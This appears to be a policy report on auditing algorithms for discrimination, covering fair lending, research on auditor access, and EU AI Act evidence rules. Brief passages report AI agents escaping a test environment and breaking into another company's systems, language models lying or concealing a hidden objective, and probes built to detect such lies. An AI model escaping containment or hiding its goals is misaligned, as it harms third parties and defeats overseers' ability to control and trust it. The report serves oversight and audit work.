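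A private claimant can't send examiners into a bank. Published data may reveal a gap in mortgage approvals, but for most other loans the claimant will need a court order to get the lender's records and measure any gap. The lender may then resist handing over its model and development data by arguing that they are trade secrets, and the claimant still has to show that a less discriminatory alternative exists. State attorneys general are better placed because they can usually compel a company to produce documents during an investigation.

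The interviews suggest that banks would cut back their fair lending programmes more than one commenter on the CFPB's rule predicted. The commenter expected the programmes to stay largely unchanged because states and private claimants could still sue. But lenders said they tested their models mainly because examiners would ask to see the results, and the lawyer who described constant examinations said their institution would not do the reviews without the legal risk.

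## Does a regulator need the model? The arguments and an experiment

American bank examiners can demand a lender's records and the documents behind its model. Many regulators get less than that, and companies usually resist opening the model, so researchers have argued for years about how much access to it an auditor needs. The four main positions all expect somebody to run the model for the audit, and none relies on decision records alone. They differ on what else the auditor should have.

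### Tracing a gap to the choices behind it

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* that discrimination should be easier to prove when an algorithm makes the decision than when a person does. A manager who rejects a woman may lie about the reason or not know it. An auditor can rerun an algorithm as often as they like with one fact changed, which is impossible with a manager's decision.

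They then distinguish two algorithms. The "trainer" uses old cases to produce the "screener", which scores new people. People choose which outcome the trainer predicts, which variables it is offered, and how it is trained, including which old cases it uses. In their view, the screener follows almost mechanically from these three choices, so any discrimination it adds must come from one of them. An auditor who has the training data and the objective can find out which.

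If a police force trains a model to rank recruits by the number of arrests they are likely to make, the model will favour people who make many arrests over people who get on well with residents. An auditor can ask why the force chose that outcome and work out how a different one would have changed the ranking. An employer that says it predicts punctuality because punctuality matters most will have trouble defending that claim if it has never considered punctuality when promoting staff. The choice of training cases is harder to check. If a manager hired only those women who had interviewed badly, their later performance will make women look like weaker workers, and the interview results may not be on file.

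Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest a test for sabotage. The auditor trains a new model from the same data and objective. If it predicts much better than the company's model, the company may have built a poor one on purpose. All this depends on a legal duty to keep the training data and the other components, and they consider that duty essential.

The weak step is the claim that the screener follows mechanically, because the same data and training procedure can produce many different models, as Cen and Alur noted. Suppose a company trains 100 versions that differ only in their random starting values. All are about equally accurate, but the gap between men and women ranges from 4 to 9 percentage points. The company can pick the version with the 9-point gap, and an auditor who retrains the model will find no loss of accuracy. (Lenders rely on the same variety when they search for a fairer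 model.)

The obvious fix is to keep the chosen model too and test it directly. Kleinberg and colleagues would be unlikely to object, since they say nobody can learn what an algorithm will do by reading its code, and they want auditors to try out changes to individual applications. So their argument for development data holds up well for finding the cause of a gap, but not for measuring its size.

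### Testing what a pricing rule does

Gillis (2022) takes nearly the opposite view in *The Input Fallacy*, a paper about lending. Regulators have traditionally examined the variables a lender uses, and she thinks this misleads them once a machine learning model sets the price.

Banning a protected characteristic as an input does little if other variables reveal it. Gillis could predict applicants' age and marital status from the other variables in mortgage applications collected by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston. Banning proxies is also hard, because nobody agrees on what counts as one. In the same data, ordinary credit variables predicted race better than postcodes did, although the postcode is the classic proxy. A regulator could instead allow only an approved list of variables, but that makes predictions less accurate and may exclude people who have no formal credit history but always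 pay their rent. Removing race can even widen a gap between groups, since the same fact may mean different things in different groups and a model without race as an input has to treat that fact the same way for everyone.

Some developers try to get around this by training a model with race included and then entering the same race for everyone when they use it. *Orthogonalizing Inputs* (Gillis, 2024) reports that the choice of variables in such models can be unstable, and that differences between the models lead to meaningfully different gaps.

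Her alternative has three steps:

1. The lender settles on its variables and its pricing rule.
2. The regulator applies the rule to a data set of hypothetical borrowers.
3. The regulator compares the prices that different groups would pay.

She calls this outcome testing. It requires more than decision records, because the regulator has to run the lender's rule on people the lender has never dealt with. But the regulator can do the test before anyone has taken out a loan.

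The result depends heavily on which borrowers the regulator treats as comparable. These figures are invented:

| Borrowers compared | Extra interest paid by Black borrowers |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.8 percentage points |
| Same income and debts | 0.5 |
| Same income, debts and credit score | 0.1 |

A regulator who accepts the credit score as a fair basis for prices will find almost nothing wrong, while one who thinks the score partly reflects past disadvantage will find a substantial gap. Gillis concedes that choosing between these views is a value judgement. She also proposes comparing a new rule with an older one. If the lender's previous method had produced a gap of 1.1 points, the new rule would be an improvement even with a gap of 0.8. In 2019, the CFPB published results of such a comparison for the online lender Upstart, although Upstart had done the analysis itself.

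Bartlett, Morse and colleagues argue in *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts* that policies focused on outputs may permit illegitimate discrimination or lead to corrections that are unlikely to be lawful. They would test whether each input systematically penalises qualified members of a protected group. Gillis replies that even traditional credit variables would probably fail such a strict test, and lenders might then have to charge everyone the same. The legal concern resembles the CFPB's concern about race-conscious lending, but it is mostly about what the regulator does after finding a gap, so it is a poor reason not to measure one.

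Another problem with hypothetical borrowers is that they never repay or default. *Differential Validity in Fair Lending* (Caro, Gillis and Nelson, 2026) argues that enforcement focuses too little on whether a model predicts equally well for every group. To check that, an auditor needs to know whether real borrowers repaid.

### Queries as the minimum

Cen and Alur start from the idea that an audit has to reach a conclusion about one particular system. The same data and procedure can produce many models, so only access to the finished model can support such a conclusion. Query access is the least intrusive form of that access. An auditor can also reuse the same queries on different companies' systems, or on the same system after the company has rebuilt it, and can test situations that haven't come up yet. In *Auditing AI*, Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues compare querying a model to crash-testing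 a car without taking it apart.

The argument is partly about trade secrets. Cen and Alur consider the training procedure the most valuable secret a company has, whereas queries reveal only what the system does. But with enough queries an auditor could in theory reconstruct the model, so Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues suggest that a cap on the number of queries may be appropriate.

Cen and Alur don't think queries are always enough, since the answers reveal nothing about the developers' intentions or whether they worked carefully. To decide what more an auditor needs, they treat the audit as a hypothesis test. Suppose the law allowed a gap of up to η between two groups' selection rates, p₁ and p₂. The auditor could start from either presumption:

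- Presume compliance, |p₁ − p₂| ≤ η, and require strong evidence of a violation.
- Presume a violation, |p₁ − p₂| > η, and require strong evidence of compliance.

The invented city had a 5-point gap, with a confidence interval from 1.6 to 8.4 points. If the law allowed 3 points, an auditor who presumed compliance could not find the city in violation, and one who presumed a violation could not clear it. When the data are this imprecise, the side with the burden of proof loses, so the other side has no reason to hand over more data. Cen and Alur point out that New York's hiring law requires "statistically significant" audits without saying which presumption applies. If the law presumes compliance, employers do best by supplying as few records as they can.

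Auditors found the ethnic gap in Dutch student grant checks and the racial bias in the American care-management score from records alone, so calling query access the minimum seems too strong for a system already in use. Cen and Alur would count some such records as black-box access, which makes the disagreement smaller. Query tests reflect an AI system's behaviour in practice only if the model answering the queries is the one the company uses on people. Cen and Alur say the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to that behaviour, but their own list of unsolved problems includes how to guarantee that the model is the same.

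### What queries cannot rule out

Casper and colleagues accept that queries are useful but think a rigorous audit needs more, mainly because no auditor can try every input. If the city's scoring system used forty yes-or-no facts, there would be about 1.1 trillion possible claimants, and a million queries would cover roughly one in a million of them. Queries can therefore prove that a failure exists but not that there is none. The result also depends on which inputs the auditor thought of, and a company that knows the test can correct the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying problem.

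With internal access, an auditor can search for failures more systematically. In a neural network, gradients measure how much each small change in the input would change the output, so a program can follow them towards inputs that make the model fail. The auditor can also look for specific information inside the model. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot suspected of telling users what they want to hear. If its internal calculations contain no trace of whether the user is conservative or liberal, the chatbot probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. An auditor could look for ethnic origin in a welfare model in the same way. Finding it would be weaker evidence than not finding it, because a model can contain information that it doesn't use.

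They also want auditors to have documents, code, data and the company's own test results. These help an auditor decide where to look and trace a fault to its cause, and may reveal what the company knew.

Most of Casper and colleagues' evidence comes from models that process images or text, and they acknowledge that thoroughly explaining a large model is still an unsolved problem. It is unclear how much of this evidence applies to a fraud score with 15 variables, where an auditor can cover most realistic cases with queries. Internal access also doesn't guarantee an explanation, as the journalists found with Amsterdam's model. The case for giving auditors documents is stronger, since documents can reveal a badly chosen target like that of the care-management score. Casper and colleagues also recommend that every audit report state what access the auditor had, which would take almost no effort.

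### Trade secrets, privacy and cost

When Google lobbied the EU over the draft AI Act in 2021, it said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as checking inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated and describe three ways to give auditors access to a model while its developer keeps control of it.

The company can keep the model on its own servers and run the auditor's code there. The auditor can first develop the tests on a mock model with mock data. But it isn't always obvious which results are safe to release. A small part of the parameters probably reveals little, while some combinations of internal values would let the auditor rebuild the rest. The two sides therefore need someone to settle disputes.

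The auditor can instead work in a secure room at the company. This costs more but allows much freer testing, and it has precedents in more dangerous industries. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities.

Contracts and professional rules can also bind auditors to secrecy, as they do in finance. Casper and colleagues suggest that a company's own engineers may be a bigger risk than its auditors, because competitors regularly try to hire the engineers.

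On-site access is of little use if the company sets the terms. In 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation consisted of three researchers spending six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. A regulator would need legal powers to get better terms.

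Decision records reveal little about how a model works but a great deal about the people in those records, whereas the code and settings are valuable secrets that usually contain no personal details. A company could leave the auditor with nothing by citing privacy to withhold the records and trade secrecy to withhold the code and settings. EU data protection law requires access to be necessary and proportionate, but the Dutch student grant audit showed that auditors can measure a gap from rounded totals without seeing anyone's file. Querying the model is safer for privacy, though people have extracted training data from language models this way.

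The effort required also depends on the system. Cen and Alur expect queries to take little effort because auditors can reuse a standard test, but in Rotterdam, creating realistic profiles took a lot of work.

### An experiment with three resources

In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how much an auditor gains from seeing further into the model, having more queries or examples, and using more computing power. Cen, a co-author, had earlier argued for query access as the minimum. They simulated audits in which they varied all three resources, with a neural network they call a probe as the auditor. They trained the probe on cases where they knew the right answer and then tested it on new ones.

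The first task was to estimate a demographic parity gap, measured here as the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups.

The researchers built 1,650 small classifiers, each trained on 5,000 invented people described by five variables, including group membership. They penalised the gap when training some classifiers and rewarded it when training others, to produce a wide range of gaps. They used 1,155 classifiers to train the probe, 242 to tune it and 253 to test it.

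The probe received 4, 10, 50 or 100 queries, half from each group, along with the classifier's answers. At the lowest level of access, those answers were only predictions. Higher levels provided the logit, which is the raw number behind the prediction, and then the classifier's three hidden layers, which hold its intermediate calculations, starting with the layer closest to the output. The probe had between 500 and 200,000 parameters, and the researchers ran every combination 64 times with different random settings.

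The second task was to spot substituted answers. The researchers trained another 1,500 small classifiers. Half of the answers given to the probe were honest, and half came from the right classifier but for a different person. This person was as similar as possible to the one in the query, but the classifier made the opposite prediction for them with about the same confidence. In the third task, the probe had to detect lies in the output of four large language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters.

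| Task | More internal access | More queries or examples | A larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap | Error fell by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error fell by 0.04 to 0.10 | Error fell by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Spot substituted answers | AUC rose from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Helped up to about 100 queries per classifier | Rarely helped |
| Detect familiar lies | AUC rose by 0.13 with one hidden layer and by at most 0.01 with each further one | AUC rose by 0.17 without hidden layers and by 0.06 with them | AUC rose by at most 0.035 |

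When the error falls by 0.04, the estimated gap is 4 percentage points closer to the true gap on average. The benefit from extra queries shown in the table is for probes with at least 10,000 parameters. With 100 queries and a large probe, the predictions alone gave quite accurate estimates, and seeing inside the classifier added little.

### Why the tasks gave different answers

An auditor can calculate a demographic parity gap from the model's outputs alone, though chance limits the precision of the estimate. If the answers are yes or no and about half are yes, a gap estimated by counting them has a standard error of 10 percentage points with 100 queries and 1 point with 10,000. Submitting 10,000 queries to a scoring system is usually feasible, so for this measure the case for internal access is probably even weaker than the experiment suggests. The benefit of a larger probe may be specific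 to the experiment's method, because an auditor can calculate the gap by subtracting one average from another, without training a neural network.

A substituted answer is different because a bare yes or no doesn't show which person it belongs to. In the experiment, a probe given only predictions did no better than chance, however many queries or parameters it had. Adding the logit raised the AUC by 0.08 on average, and adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added another 0.05, presumably because it still carried traces of the person whose data had really gone in. The resulting average AUC of about 0.69 is still far from reliable detection.

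With the language models, a probe with access to one hidden layer did nearly as well as a probe with access to all of them. A probe with 3,000 examples and no access to hidden layers reached an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.92 for a probe with 100 examples and access to one, so more data could largely make up for less access. But these results were for the kind of lie the probes had trained on, in which the model was instructed to deceive. On unfamiliar kinds of lie, the average AUC of probes with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On some of these kinds, more access or more data made the results worse, perhaps because the probe had learned the details of one kind of lie too closely.

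Goyal and colleagues conclude that audit rules should specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose. If a company refuses internal access, for example, a regulator might accept more data instead. That seems sensible for measuring gaps, but the substituted answers show that more data can't always replace internal access.

### How far the results apply to regulators

The fairness experiment left out most of what made the real audits difficult. The data had no missing values and only five variables, compared with 315 in Rotterdam's model. The probe always had access to each person's group membership. The queries came from the same population used to calculate the true gap, whereas a real auditor with query access has to guess who will apply. Before the audit, the probe was trained on more than a thousand classifiers with known gaps, which no regulator could collect.

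The experiment covered only one fairness measure, which can be calculated without data on outcomes. It therefore can't show what an auditor needs to compare error rates or calibration, or to discover that the developers chose the wrong target. It also doesn't settle whether Kleinberg and colleagues are right about development data or Casper and colleagues about documents, because the probe used neither. The probe estimated the size of a gap and did not investigate the cause.

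Some of the figures also slightly overstate how well a real auditor would do. The paper's main comparisons use the best of the 64 runs, chosen by performance on the test cases themselves, and a real auditor can't tell which of 64 estimates is closest to the truth. But a better auditing method might achieve more with the same access.

Goyal and colleagues also cite an auditing game from 2025, in which teams tried to uncover a language model's hidden objective. A team with access to the model's weights (its parameters) and training data found the objective, but the team that could only query the model did not. This supports Casper and colleagues' position in cases where a model may be concealing something. But the successful team had both the weights and the data, so the result alone doesn't show which of them mattered. With so few teams, the result could also easily have been different.

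### Checking that the evidence is genuine

Any of these methods can fail if the company misrepresents the system it uses, for example by supplying a different model, altered records or only the favourable cases. The experiment suggests that internal access can help detect some substitutions, but a regulator has simpler checks, most of which don't involve looking inside the model.

The regulator should choose the test cases. Gillis notes that a regulator can keep its data set of hypothetical borrowers from the lender until the test, so that the lender can't tune its prices to it. Kleinberg and colleagues describe the same precaution in a Netflix contest, which judged prediction models on data that Netflix had not made public. With decision records, the regulator can pick cases at random by date or case number and refuse an extract prepared by the company. If a company has altered 2% of its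 records, even a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ = 0.95).

The auditor still has to recognise an altered record, which is easier if the system has kept logs from the start. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists access to system logs among the conditions for an effective audit, and poor logging and documentation among the main obstacles. A useful log stores the inputs, score, time and model version for each decision, and staff can't edit it afterwards. The auditor can then feed logged cases back into the model the company has supplied. If the log gives Vera's score as 0.81 and the model returns 0.64, either the record or the model is wrong. If thousands of scores match exactly, the model is almost certainly the one that produced them. This works only if the company keeps every version of the model, which matters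 a lot for systems it retrains weekly.

A matching score doesn't prove that the log is complete, because the company may have deleted cases. To find missing cases, the auditor needs records the company doesn't control. For a welfare system, these could be bank payments, appeals, court files or letters claimants have kept. If the bank's data show that 60 people lost their benefits in March after an investigation and the log contains only 45 of them, 15 are missing. The Dutch student grant audit didn't include this kind of check on the records DUO supplied.

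Cryptographic commitments make it harder for a company to change evidence later. On the day it starts using a model, the company runs the model file through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and sends the string to the regulator. It does the same with each day's log. The regulator can't reconstruct the file from the string, so the company reveals no secrets. In an audit two years later, the regulator computes the string again from the file it receives, and even a tiny change to the file will produce a different string. Hashing takes little computing and very little expertise. A more advanced technique, the zero-knowledge proof, lets a company prove that the committed model produced a particular score without handing over the model, but creating the proof takes far more computing than creating the score.

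A commitment proves only that a file has stayed the same since the company registered it. The company could have registered a model it never used, or logged false inputs from the first day, so the regulator would still have to replay logged cases and compare some of them with outside records.

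## The EU AI Act: data sets first, source code last

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets the order in which national authorities can examine a high-risk AI system. They can see its documents and development data first, and its source code only as a last resort. The order doesn't cover records of the system's decisions, so authorities have to obtain those under other rules. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and postponed most of the duties that authorities are supposed to check.

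### What a provider has to hand over

Each member state appoints market surveillance authorities, which check products that are already on sale or in use. For AI in financial services, this is normally the financial supervisor. For policing, migration and the courts, it is the data protection authority or a similarly independent body. The European Commission's *Article 74* gives the order of access:

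1. The provider gives the authority full access to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data, as far as the authority needs them for its tasks. This can include remote access.
2. The authority gets the source code only if it makes a reasoned request and meets two conditions. It must need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and it must have exhausted the tests and audits based on data and documents, or found them insufficient.

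In the first step, regulators get the documentation, which must state what the system is designed to optimise, and the development data, which can show that the system was trained on too few people in some group, as Rotterdam's model was. But neither shows how the finished model treats people.

The second condition contains an "or", so an authority doesn't have to run every possible test before it asks for the code. A provider that wants to delay can still argue that some useful test remains. The first condition covers only the Act's own requirements, which concern matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. An authority therefore can't request the code under these conditions if it only wants to find out whether an employer broke equality law.

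Article 74 doesn't mention query access, but it extends the EU's general market surveillance rules to AI systems. Those rules let authorities obtain samples of a product, even under a false name, and reverse-engineer them. An authority could probably sign up for a hiring tool as an ordinary customer and submit test CVs. However, the rules were written with physical goods in mind, and a provider that sells only through negotiated contracts would be hard to approach this way.

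### Whether "source code" includes the parameters

Source code normally means the instructions that programmers write, and developers usually store a trained model's parameters in a separate file. An authority with only the code could see how the provider trained the model but might be unable to reproduce any of its scores, as the journalists in Rotterdam were before they received the model file.

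The wording of Annex VII suggests that Article 74 leaves the parameters out, because legislators mentioned parameters in the annex and presumably could have done so in the article too. Annex VII deals with notified bodies, independent organisations that check certain products before sale. If all other reasonable means have failed, a notified body can get access to the "trained models of the AI system, including its relevant parameters", according to the text published by the European Commission. This access is subject to the law on trade secrets, according to the fuller extract reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

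The narrow reading of "source code" is probably right, but it would be odd for an inspector paid by the provider to see more than the public authority that later investigates a complaint. That reading would also make source code access, the last resort, nearly useless for machine learning, where the parameters determine the scores. An authority that needs the trained model has a decent case for getting it under the general market surveillance rules, which let authorities demand access to software embedded in a product if they need it to assess compliance. Article 74 leaves those powers intact. The authority should cite both the Act and the general rules, and name the parameters in its request.

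Notified bodies will review few of the systems discussed so far, because only biometric systems currently need their approval among the listed high-risk uses. A company that builds a hiring or welfare tool does its own assessment, as Napolitano points out, so a market surveillance authority may be the first outsider to examine the development data.

### Getting decision records from deployers

The Act requires providers to design high-risk systems to record events automatically. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must keep any logs under their control for at least six months, monitor the system, tell people that they are subject to AI-assisted decisions, and cooperate with authorities. If the system runs on the provider's servers, the provider may hold the logs instead, and it has a similar duty to keep them.

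Authorities can demand the logs from either company. Article 74 applies the general market surveillance powers, which include requests for data, to everyone the Act regulates, including deployers. But the logs may be of little use, because the Act sets out detailed contents only for certain biometric systems. For other uses, the log has to help people spot risks and monitor the system, but it need not include a caseworker's decision or what happened to the person afterwards. A log that met these requirements could have omitted the choices of Dutch student grant staff, which caused most of the ethnic gap.

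Six months is also short. Algorithm Audit examined student grant checks ten years after they took place, and the Barcelona audit needed five years of records to show that the gap between men and women was shrinking. Deployers must keep logs for longer if the system's purpose calls for it, but data protection law pushes them to delete personal data. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* says that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that the policies cover a particular AI system or that anybody knows how to retrieve its logs.

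### Equality bodies now have to ask another authority

Equality bodies, human rights institutions and data protection authorities also need evidence about AI systems. Article 77 gives them a right to it, which the 2026 amendment changed considerably. These are the main differences between the two versions of *Article 77*:

| | Original text | Amended text |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the rights body asks | Not specified, so it could ask the company | The market surveillance authority |
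| What it can ask for | Documentation kept under the Act | Information or documentation kept under the Act |
| Which systems | Listed high-risk uses | No such limit |
| Testing | It can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of a high-risk system | Unchanged |

The market surveillance authority must grant access "without undue delay" and, where necessary, get the material from the provider or deployer. The original right to request material directly from the company never took effect because the amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before Article 77 began to apply.

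The main argument for the change is efficiency. Ireland alone has nine rights bodies under Article 77, and a company might otherwise receive overlapping requests from several of them. The market surveillance authority may also already hold the documents and understand them better. In January 2026, the EU's data protection bodies supported a central contact point, provided that market surveillance authorities only pass requests on and data protection authorities keep their own powers (EDPB and EDPS, 2026).

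Rights bodies objected to the proposal. IHREC's *Observations on the draft revised Interpretative Note* (2025), a letter from Ireland's human rights and equality commission, welcomed the wider range of systems but warned that market surveillance authorities would become gatekeepers. Equinet and ENNHRI, the European networks of equality bodies and human rights institutions, feared delays, filtered information and dependence on an authority that might lack staff or interest. Their joint statement, included in the College voor de Rechten van de Mens' *Inbreng College op mondeling overleg Omnibus Digitaal en Omnibus AI* (2026), also argued that the change could conflict with a 2024 directive that gives equality bodies effective rights to the information they need to establish discrimination.

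The final regulation partly answers this objection. The European Parliament and Council explain in its preamble that rights bodies keep any power they have under other laws to question companies directly. A body that can already compel employers to produce records therefore loses little, but one with weak powers has to rely on another authority's cooperation. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights groups, still calls the result disappointing, especially for systems used by police and migration authorities. A fixed deadline would have helped, because "undue delay" is vague and the logs may disappear after six months.

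The right to request a test may be more valuable than the right to documents. If the documents are insufficient to establish whether someone has infringed fundamental rights law, the rights body can make a reasoned request for testing, which the market surveillance authority must organise within a reasonable time. This is the closest the Act comes to giving an equality body query access. IHREC argues that documents are insufficient if, for example, they lack error rates by protected characteristic. It also wants rights bodies involved at every stage of the test, which is sensible because the choice of test cases largely determines what a test can find.

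### Using sensitive data to look for bias

Logs rarely record ethnic origin, religion or health. EU data protection law treats these as special categories of data and restricts their use, but sex and age are not special categories. The original Act made an exception that let providers of high-risk systems use such data when they needed it to detect and correct bias. Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026, extends the exception to deployers of those systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. An employer can now use the data to check the results of a live hiring tool for bias, a use that He and colleagues had identified as missing from the earlier rules.

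The company must show that the data is strictly necessary and that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must secure the data, keep other parties from accessing it, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. The newly added companies may act only against biases that are likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

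Two of these conditions could hinder an outside audit. The ban on access by other parties may prevent an employer from sending its data to an independent auditor or a statistics office, although the employer might argue that an auditor working on its instructions is not another party. Once the company has deleted the data, an authority can check only the totals that remain. Article 4a is written for companies, so a regulator that wants to match records with ethnic data, as in the student grant audit, needs another legal basis.

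EDRi fears that the extension will make sensitive data a normal part of AI development, including for systems that escape most of the Act's oversight. The EDPB and EDPS wanted to confine it to cases where the bias could do serious enough harm. Equinet and ENNHRI broadly supported it but wanted a closer link to specific duties to prevent discrimination. The student grant case is a good argument for the extension, since DUO's lack of data on origin helped hide a large gap for a decade. But Article 4a doesn't oblige the newly added companies to look for bias, so an employer worried about the result can choose not to test for it.

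### When the tool runs on another company's model

Many newer tools use another company's general-purpose model, such as a large language model. The tool's provider may know little about how that company trained the model. Under Article 25, the two companies must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. The 2026 amendment made breaches of this duty subject to fines.

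If a national authority still can't get the information it needs about the model, Article 75 lets it ask for help from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The AI Office can enforce access and has 30 days to pass on whatever it considers relevant. The national authority depends on the AI Office's judgement, much as equality bodies now depend on the judgement of the national authority.

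If one company or corporate group makes both the model and the tool, the AI Office itself supervises the provider, with exceptions for areas such as policing and regulated products. It also supervises AI built into very large online platforms, which would include Facebook's delivery of job ads. Its powers are broader than those in Article 74, because it can order companies to provide access to their AI systems, explain them and preserve data. It can also impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company refuses to comply.

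Employers that use such a tool remain under national supervision. The AI Office might therefore examine the model while a national authority holds the decision records, and neither could explain a gap without the other's evidence. A national authority that suspects the provider of a breach can ask the AI Office to act but may wait four months to learn whether the Office will do so.

### What applies now and what has to wait

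| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The wider permission to use sensitive data (Article 4a) |
| 2 August 2026 | Powers of authorities and rights bodies (Articles 74, 75 and 77) |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses such as hiring, including data quality and logging |
| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

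Authorities therefore have powers over high-risk systems, but almost none of the duties specific to those systems apply yet. Even the rules that define which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027. Until then, someone who suspects that a hiring tool discriminates has to rely mainly on equality and data protection law, as the complainants against Meta did.

If a provider puts a hiring tool on the market before 2 December 2027, the Act's high-risk rules will cover it only after a significant change to its design. The date of the first sale counts, so the provider can keep selling the same version to new employers. EDRi warns that this rewards companies for launching early. The exemption's broad wording seems to remove the authority's access rights under Article 74 as well. It is also unclear whether retraining a model on new data changes its design, which matters a lot for tools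 that providers retrain every week.

### The draft standard on bias

The Act does not specify how providers should test for bias, and technical standards are supposed to fill that gap. If a provider follows a standard that the EU has formally adopted for the Act, authorities presume that the provider meets the requirements the standard covers.

The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to *AI Act* (EPRS, 2025), a timeline from the European Parliament's research service. When the service updated the timeline in October 2026, the EU had published only one standard, on quality management. The draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, had just opened for public comment. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) will skip the final vote if the comment stage has a positive outcome, and will leave any comments for the next version. The first edition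 could therefore contain faults that commenters have already pointed out.

According to Napolitano, the draft requires the provider to identify the groups at risk, choose and justify a measure for each risk, and set its error tolerances before testing. The provider records these choices in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the technical documentation, so authorities can obtain it in the first step of Article 74. The burden of proof is on the provider to show that the system is acceptable. By Cen and Alur's reasoning, this gives the provider a reason to collect more data.

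The draft is weak for audits of deployed systems because it lets the provider set its own tolerances and requires tests only of the data and the system's output. It only recommends tests of real-world outcomes, which Amsterdam needed to find the bias in its corrected model. *Standardised bias?* also questions whether standards bodies have the legitimacy to settle moral questions that legislators left open. Following the standard would not protect a company from a discrimination claim, because the presumption of conformity covers only the AI Act.

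### One complaint, step by step

Suppose that in May 2028 Nadia, who has a degree from Morocco, applies for an office job at a supermarket chain, and the chain rejects her within minutes. It has told applicants that it uses an AI tool to draw up its shortlist. Nadia complains to the national equality body.

The equality body first checks when the tool went on sale. The provider launched it in February 2028, so the high-risk duties apply. If the provider had launched it three months earlier and not changed its design since, the complaint could have proceeded only under equality and data protection law.

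The equality body then asks the market surveillance authority for the documentation, and the authority gets it from the provider. Assuming the draft standard has been adopted by then, the documentation includes a bias profile. The provider chose the demographic parity gap as its measure, set a tolerance of 4 percentage points, and found a gap of 2 points in tests on other employers' applicants. The authority also inspects the development data, where only 300 of 40,000 CVs list a degree from outside Europe. This small share is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show how the tool treats such applicants.

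Next, the authority demands the chain's logs, which show whom the tool shortlisted from 2,400 applicants. The logs don't include ethnic origin, and the chain has never used Article 4a to collect it. National law in this case lets the authority have the logs matched with official statistics. The matched data show that the tool shortlisted 324 of 1,800 applicants without a migration background (18%) and 72 of 600 with a non-European background (12%).

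The measured gap is 6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.9 to 9.1, so the true gap could be within the provider's 4-point tolerance or well above it. Under the draft standard, that uncertainty counts against the provider.

To look for a cause, the equality body asks for a test. The authority runs 400 real CVs through the tool twice, changing only the country of the applicant's degree. The tool shortlists 80 of the applicants when their degrees are from an EU country and 52 when they are from Morocco. The provider blames the underlying language model, which another company built. If that company won't explain how its model handles foreign degrees, the authority can ask the AI Office to get the information.

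A request for the source code would probably fail, because the tests have already shown that the tool marks down Moroccan degrees. The authority can order the provider to correct the tool. Nadia's claim against the chain falls under equality law, and the chain may have to explain why someone with a Moroccan degree is less suited to the job.

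## Choosing which systems to audit first

Nadia could complain only because the supermarket chain had told her it used an AI tool. People who don't know that a system has scored them can't report it, and the regulator may not know about the system either. Even a regulator with a complete list could probably audit only a small share of the systems each year, so how it chooses them can matter as much as the access it gets.

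### Finding the systems

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both houses, concludes that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them and their rights. Britain has many regulators that deal with some of the harms, but no single body co-ordinates them. The committee's summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), calls for a law requiring organisations to say when they use AI that can significantly affect people, and for a new oversight body to which anyone could take concerns. Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (2026) reports that high-risk systems would also need approval before use. This would also give the regulator a list of those systems. The government had two months to reply, and Privacy International's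 *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says the deadline passed without any commitments.

For now, British regulators have to work from partial lists. The main one is a public collection of transparency records, in which government bodies describe the algorithmic tools they use. It held 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them less than a year old (Data in government, *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government*, 2025), and 125 by April 2026 (*Designing transparency for government AI*). By the end of 2025, the government had published records of all the relevant tools it had identified in its departments, as it had promised, but the promise didn't cover the departments' associated public bodies. When a member of parliament asked in February 2026 whether there was a register of AI systems across government, the minister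 pointed to these records (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026). The records don't cover private employers or lenders.

The length of such a list is a poor measure of how much AI a government uses. Estonia, with about 1.4 million people, has over 140 uses of AI in its public sector, according to the *Report on Auditing Discrimination and Bias within Estonian Public Sector ADM Systems* (2024) by the country's Gender Equality and Equal Treatment Commissioner's Office. Britain has about fifty times as many people but fewer entries in its records, presumably because they cover only tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public.

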